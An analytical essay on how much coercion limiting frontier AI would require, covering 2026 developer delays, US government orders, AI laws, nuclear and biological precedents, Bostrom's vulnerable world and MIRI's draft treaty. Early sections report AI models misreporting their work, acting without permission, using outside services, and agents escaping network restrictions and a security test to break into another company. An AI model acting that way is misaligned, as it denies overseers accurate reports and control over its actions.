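Developers have nevertheless restrained themselves several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later found, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a genuine jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure about the model's practical advantage in finding them. The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* describes Fable 5 as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos.

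In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times trying to use outside services when this could be unsafe. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI kept working on the model underlying GPT-6.1, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

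On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said six weeks was substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

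Fear of the law probably doesn't explain why these companies held back. No American statute forbade them to release Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1. A California law did require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but the maximum fine was $1 million per violation, which is hardly enough to make a company cancel a flagship product.

Fear of liability is more plausible. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A customer would have an obvious reason to sue if an agent misused their accounts and then misled them about what it did. Florida's attorney general was also putting pressure on OpenAI at the time, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Neither company gave fear of lawsuits as its reason, but a company would be unlikely to say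 so publicly.

Reputation and ordinary commercial judgement may explain more. Sam Altman described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a worrying one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how reputation can push rivals in the same direction. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and a single day's price is poor evidence.

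These cases count against the bleakest version of the argument, in which no developer ever gives up anything. OpenAI's is the most impressive, because Anthropic was selling a stronger model at the time. But each delay lasted only weeks or a couple of months, and each company could keep selling an earlier model in the meantime. The cases show that developers will accept a short delay to fix a defect they have found or to improve their safeguards. A limit on superintelligence would require them to give up the main thing they are trying to build, perhaps for decades. Amodei doesn't offer that, and calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law to block the training or release of models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards, so even the head of a company that delayed its own model would like the state to compel other developers.

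If fear of lawsuits was part of the reason for any of this restraint, then that restraint depended partly on force, because the state uses force to collect damages too. In that case, libertarians who favour liability can't use the same cases to show that force is unnecessary.

### Requests from Washington

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary cooperation to legislation. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give security agencies early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement gives the government no authority to block a launch.

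Ten days later, on 12 June, the government in effect blocked one anyway, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone that same day.

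Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the legal basis novel, because the department had never treated access to a model as an export. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that by 1 July the department had lifted the controls on Anthropic altogether, still without an explanation.

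Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although it thought the order disproportionate. No voluntary commitment has ever stopped a frontier model so quickly. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The coercion was effective, but it was the kind Hayek warned about, because the company could not have known in advance what would trigger it.

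The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, returned to voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

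It had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

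The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The technical controls should, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Three signatories had already disclosed such incidents. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but neither requires a company to stop any activity.

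The libertarian reaction was fairly warm. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of developers choosing their own auditors without a government licence. It also points out that the promises may have some force behind them, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that broke a public promise. But the institute worries about how much the accord leaves open. A new developer that never signed would not be bound by it. It is also unclear who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a company whose controls fall short would face a fine or another export order. The institute thinks this vagueness invites abuse, and cites the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

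The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, made a quieter request after several developers told it that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not establish whether all the developers had complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause.

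VandeHei also reports that officials have privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If that is accurate, the government's requests have become very hard to distinguish from orders. Since June, every developer has known that the government can shut down a model with a letter, so a developer's compliance with a request is poor evidence that requests work on their own.

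### What the law now requires

Binding laws on frontier AI exist, but most are new and require much less than advocates of coercion want. The table compares the main ones with the accord. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the RAISE Act.

| | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
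| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None | Deadlines from 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Test models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
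| RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

None of these laws limits the size of the models a developer may train. SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a developer's published framework legally binding. But the developer writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this could punish a company for secretly ignoring a promise to pause but could not stop it from openly withdrawing one, as Anthropic did. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

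The penalties also differ greatly in size. A company with a turnover of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the Californian fine would not change its decision about a race worth billions. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The European Commission can also limit AI directly by ordering a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw its model from the European market, although the developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

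Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026, and New York's law is not yet in effect. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's law. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the group had misread the framework. It is too early to say that binding law has worked better than voluntary commitments. But the voluntary commitments made the laws easier to write, since all three laws build on frameworks that companies had already published.

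Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to go much further. A bill they announced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment and to make AI safe. It would also ban the export of AI chips to countries without similar protections, in an attempt to deter developers from moving abroad. Congress has not passed the bill. It is closer to a cap on chips than any existing law, though much of its support comes from people worried about jobs and electricity bills.

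By contrast, Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) lets the government restrict the private ownership or use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. Limits on AI remain possible under the law, since preventing a catastrophe would surely be a compelling interest. But officials would have to show that the danger was real and that no milder restriction would suffice, which is difficult when experts disagree about whether there is any danger. The law also binds only Montana's state and local governments, so a federal cap on training compute would override it.

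### Genes, germs and bombs

Scientists and governments have tried to limit dangerous technologies before, with very different amounts of force.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Biologists complied, with no known exceptions. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

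The Asilomar pause, often cited as proof that a profession can govern itself, held for several months, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The pause was short, there were few laboratories, and hardly anyone was yet making money from the work. On the last evening of the conference, a law professor also warned the scientists that they could face ruinous lawsuits if somebody fell ill, and this seems to have helped them agree. The later rules had a penalty behind them too. The physician Martin Cline lost federal grants after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. Withdrawing a grant is much gentler than sending the police, but it works only on people who need the grant. Frontier developers depend instead on investors and customers, who mostly want them to go faster.

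The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in the same year as Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, yet it expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

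This is the clearest case of a promise failing because nobody could check it. It also shows that a promise is more likely to hold when the weapon seems to have little use. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty, and kept to that without inspectors. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. Moscow saw more use for them, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Any government that believed it could control superintelligence would find it enormously attractive, so a treaty on AI would probably resemble the Soviet case more than the American one.

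Nuclear weapons have had the most enforcement of the three. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors count nuclear material, while governments control exports and impose sanctions on violators. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw its support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

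Force doesn't fully explain the low number of nuclear-armed states. Sweden had a serious programme and gave it up largely for its own reasons, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Force also hasn't always worked. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the 1981 bombing of its reactor made Iraq pursue a weapon more seriously and in greater secrecy.

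Even so, the nuclear record is much better than the biological one, and inspection backed by penalties is probably an important reason. Part of the difference is physical, because enriching uranium takes large, distinctive plants, whereas a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. The treaty also required less of the strongest countries than a limit on frontier AI would. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and concentrated on stopping everyone else, while an AI limit would have to begin with the leaders.

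## How much force would a worldwide limit take?

Governments can enforce a limit on nuclear weapons without watching most people, because hardly anyone can enrich uranium. A limit on something anyone could make at home would be much harder to enforce. The force needed for a worldwide limit on AI therefore depends largely on how many people could break it and how much damage one of them could do.

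### Black balls

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided the black ones through luck.

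His main example is a world in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered this in 1933. He could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. This is the optimistic version, since in the pessimistic one societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

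The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means killing at least 15% of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

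- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

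He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring disaster:

| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few of the many people who are able to |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | A few powerful states with strong reasons to act |
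| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Vast numbers of people who each do slight damage |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who have miscalculated |

The Type-0 case has some precedent. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

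AI could belong to more than one type. A released model that let anyone make a plague would be Type-1. Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as Type-2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A superintelligence that everyone wrongly believed to be safe would be Type-0. Force would not help in that case, because a world government that shared the mistake would also build the superintelligence.

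### Four ways out

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, make policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He finds the first two weak.

Ending all technological development would require nearly all invention everywhere to stop, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He accepts narrower restrictions. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant with less energy. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against. But this mostly buys time, which does not solve the problem if attack remains much easier than defence.

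Changing motives has a similar weakness. If one person can destroy the world, halving the number of people who want to do so achieves little. He estimates that it would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would take, and the answer could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number prevents a disaster only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so halving helps in about 10% of cases if the possible answers span three orders of magnitude, and in 5% if they span six. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, where a change of attitude in two or three governments could make a large difference.

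That leaves policing and global governance. He defines preventive policing as a state's capacity to stop nearly every seriously dangerous act before it happens. To show what an intense version might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. He calls the necklace a "freedom tag" and says in a note that he meant the name to sound Orwellian. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the necklace off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

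Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is what the cost might fall to, so the system could have cost more in 2019. He thinks that at $140 per person it would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

He also thinks people would accept harsh measures once the danger was obvious. After the loss of several great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But the first warning could come only days or hours before a disaster, which is too late to start building a surveillance system. A government could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the libertarian writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such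 a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands.

The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and world government, though readers often take it as a recommendation. It claims to have found one substantial reason in favour, which gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. It deliberately says almost nothing about the reasons against.

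The argument also supports less coercion of AI developers than it may seem to. The policing it favours would suppress acts that almost everybody condemns, such as blowing up a city, whereas training a large model is legal, popular with investors, and useful to many customers. If the danger from superintelligence is Type-2a, the world mainly lacks the ability to restrain a few governments and companies, and making everyone wear a camera around their neck would be largely irrelevant. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with Type-2a dangers, and thinks it could make them worse by strengthening states that are hostile to one another.

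### Is the world vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that people should look for neglected benefits of stronger government, but wants them to look equally hard for its neglected dangers. He also says he has never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He cites Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who compared weapons by their theoretical lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb about equal. A reader objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. More broadly, Hanson worries that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme scenarios can support more government or less, and it is very hard to weigh one unlikely catastrophe against another.

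The missing trend is good evidence that the world is not already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about black balls, because easy nuclear weapons would have appeared with no trend before them. Overcoming Bias is more persuasive on the second point. The paper describes the benefits of preventive policing in detail but relies on readers to know the dangers already, so it gives them a vivid picture of only one of the two catastrophes.

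Some defenders of free technological progress argue that the cure for a dangerous invention is usually another invention. Better vaccines and masks could protect people from an engineered virus without anyone watching the laboratories. If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but people who draw both at once always have the antidote. On this view, slowing down can be the more dangerous choice. The argument assumes that discovering an antidote is enough. But a terrorist has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so the virus could spread faster than the vaccine even if scientists discovered both on the same day.

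In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies and how they depend on one another. Governments could then restrict the few dangerous branches and leave everyone else alone, which would require far less coercion than general surveillance. But this approach suits AI especially poorly, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

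Ćirković also argues that oppression creates some of the people surveillance is supposed to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The estimate above also implies that if a surveillance state doubled the number of people who wanted to destroy civilisation, the risk would rise by only about 5% to 10%. A system that caught nearly all of them would still be worthwhile on this one measure. The effect matters more if some of the embittered people work for the surveillance system, which may not catch its own staff.

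### The terms of a draft treaty

Bostrom's paper is about technology in general. For AI, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has drafted a treaty article by article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a halt that could last for decades and that they think would have to be worldwide. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

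The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

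These limits are far below the computing used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed threshold for a ban. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but since nobody can predict that, they propose limiting computing and leaving a wide margin.

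Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the same total capacity in other chips, would have to keep them in a registered and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the limit at about the size of the cluster in a well-funded university laboratory. Running efficiently, a secret cluster of 16 H100s could cross the monitoring line of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the ban line of 10^24.

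Different parts of the treaty would put pressure on different people:

| Step | Who is coerced | What they would have to do or suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | AI developers, including some universities and start-ups | Stop large runs and get permission for medium ones |
| Chip register | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Declare the chips within 120 days, move some of them, and accept monitoring |
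| Chip production | Chip makers and their suppliers | Let inspectors track every AI chip, or stop making them |
| Research limits | Researchers, teachers, publishers and funders | Give up banned topics or face punishment |
| Inspections | Governments that have signed | Open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year |
| Export controls and sanctions | Countries that refuse to sign or break the rules, and their citizens | Go without AI chips, trade or visas |
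| "Protective Actions" | Anyone building superintelligence, and people nearby | Sabotage, seizure or military attack |

For most chip owners, the coercion would resemble ordinary regulation. The American government already stations inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. Chip owners would keep their property, and a small owner whose chips had to be moved could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

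The research limits are more intrusive. The treaty would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Researchers could still build narrow systems, such as tools for medical diagnosis. Each country would set penalties for its own researchers, and Scher and colleagues say these may need to be severe. They suggest that countries could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

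The number of people this would affect depends on where officials draw the line. The team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions more know the basics. Tracking millions of people would mean policing a profession, whereas a government could track a few hundred with little effect on anyone else.

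The rules could also change quickly. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit or widen the definition of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. This is sensible if a dangerous discovery needs a fast response. But a researcher could begin a project legally in March and be breaking the law by April, which is far from Hayek's ideal of known general rules.

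At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council, and each could veto its decisions, including whether to inspect a suspicious site. Each could therefore block inspections of its own data centres. They would still spy on each other, which the treaty encourages, but the council's formal powers would be used mainly against other countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and chips but gives the council 15 members, who could order an inspection by majority vote. That would be fairer to smaller countries, but the United States and China seem less likely to accept it.

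### When a government refuses

Yudkowsky made the military part of such a treaty famous with a 2023 essay in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban, and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for violence. Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he presented such strikes as the last resort for enforcing a predictable, universal law.

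Scher and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. Except in emergencies, countries would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment, provided the action was necessary and proportionate. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack to bring about regime change. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The team spelled out the procedure because they think a clear threat deters better.

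A country could leave the treaty only after giving 12 months' notice, and during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the members could still attack it. They could also attack a country that tried this without ever having agreed to the treaty.

A government might not be able to foresee or avoid an attack even if it stayed below 10^24 FLOP, because the treaty permits force on "credible evidence" that a country is breaking the limits or is about to, and that evidence could be wrong. The team cites as a precedent the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. But American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons, and ended its nuclear programme, in 1991. Software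 would be even harder to judge from outside, since a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers. The treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That makes violations easier to prove, but it removes one of the protections for a country with some other purpose.

The threat would also work less well against the strongest countries. Other states have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but nobody has tried this against a country that did. If Russia refused to sign, any country that attacked it would have to accept the risk of nuclear war, as Yudkowsky said openly in 2023. If China or the United States broke the treaty, there would be no stronger power to enforce it.

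There may be less violent ways to make the threat credible. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such devices would still be coercive, but nobody would have to bomb a building with people in it. The main difficulty is that secure versions do not exist yet, and in 2025 the team thought good ones would take two to five years to develop.

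### Less computing every year

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year, which would steadily weaken a fixed limit. The treaty's two lines, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, are a factor of 100 apart. If *g* is the yearly improvement, a run that starts at the ban line will fit under the monitoring line after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = 100, so

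*t* = ln 100 / ln *g*.

For *g* = 3, this gives 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a faster improvement of about sixfold a year, which gives 2.6 years. After that time, a developer could legally and without telling anyone train a model as capable as one that the treaty originally banned.

The next table shows how much compute it would take in later years to train a model as capable as one that would take 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins. It also shows how long the training would last on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that anyone could keep unmonitored.

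| Years later | Compute, threefold | Time on 16 H100s | Compute, sixfold | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 7.7 × 10^20 | 14 hours |

The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but to provide the same protection each year, it would have to shrink the largest allowed unmonitored cluster at the same rate. At threefold a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach an ordinary home computer one or two years later. At sixfold a year, it would get there in less than three years in total.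 This is a rough calculation, because home computers also lack the memory and fast connections that training large models requires. But inspectors would have trouble finding illegal clusters well before then. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

The fear that control would spread to ordinary computers therefore follows from the treaty's numbers, and the team shares it. They write that home computers would eventually become dangerous if these trends continued. They do not know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try.

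This is why the team wants to restrict research. The 100-fold gap would stay open for 20 years only if the yearly improvement were below about 26%, since 1.26^20 is roughly 100. The improvement is now at least 200% a year, which would close the gap in 4.2 years or less. A ban that halved the pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, would double that to 8.4 years at most. To protect a halt lasting decades, a ban would have to stop most of the progress and prevent sudden leaps. The team cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

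The calculation may be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, the ban line is well below the level at which the team expects models to be dangerous with the methods of 2025. If superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with those methods, improvements at the threefold rate would need more than six years to bring that down to the ban line, though nobody knows the real figure. Second, the measured rates come from a period when companies paid thousands of people to improve AI and gave them enormous clusters for experiments. Secret researchers with 16 chips would surely progress more slowly, and most researchers would probably obey the law and find other work.

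Bostrom's story about Szilard suggests how the research ban might fail. The physicists who lost their jobs still had their knowledge and a reason to wonder what the secret was. AI researchers would not have to guess, since they have already published most of the basic methods. But they would have more trouble than the physicists testing their ideas, because an idea for training large models is hard to test without a large cluster. Monitoring the chips would slow research as well as training. The two restrictions support each other, and if either failed badly, the other would probably fail soon afterwards.

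### Easy nukes or enriched uranium?

Training a frontier model is currently much more like enriching uranium than like making a bomb out of glass and a battery, because it takes a large building, a great deal of electricity and specialised equipment from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them. A government that controlled these companies and inspected the largest data centres could restrain nearly all frontier training without most people noticing. This would take roughly as much force as enforcing the nuclear treaties, which have a mixed but respectable record.

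Better training methods would make AI more like easy nukes. Like the laser enrichment that Bostrom wants to discourage, they shrink the facility that inspectors have to find. Uranium is physically hard to enrich, and although decades of research have made enrichment cheaper, nobody can do it in a kitchen. We have no comparable reason to believe that intelligence requires a warehouse full of chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

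Stolen uranium makes a limited number of bombs, but a stolen model can be copied for everyone, and running it takes far less computing than training it. The treaty is designed to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. If one already existed, governments would have to control what people did with their computers as well as what they trained on them. The same would apply if existing models could do much of the work of improving AI. In August 2025, the team judged that it was not obvious that models could do this yet. Since then, the leading developers have handed a growing share of their research to their own models, so a treaty signed now would probably need some control over use from the start.

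A limit on training could even prevent the easy-nukes problem in other fields. In *How to Be a Wise Optimist About Science and Technology* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", instructions for causing a catastrophe simply and cheaply. He thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous largely because it could discover such recipes, whether or not it obeyed its owners. If he is right, governments could choose between inspecting a few hundred data centres now and trying to police billions of people later. An advocate of limits can therefore argue that early coercion would mean less coercion overall. But this works only if the limits last. If they failed after ten years, people would still face the policing, in addition to the inspections already carried out.

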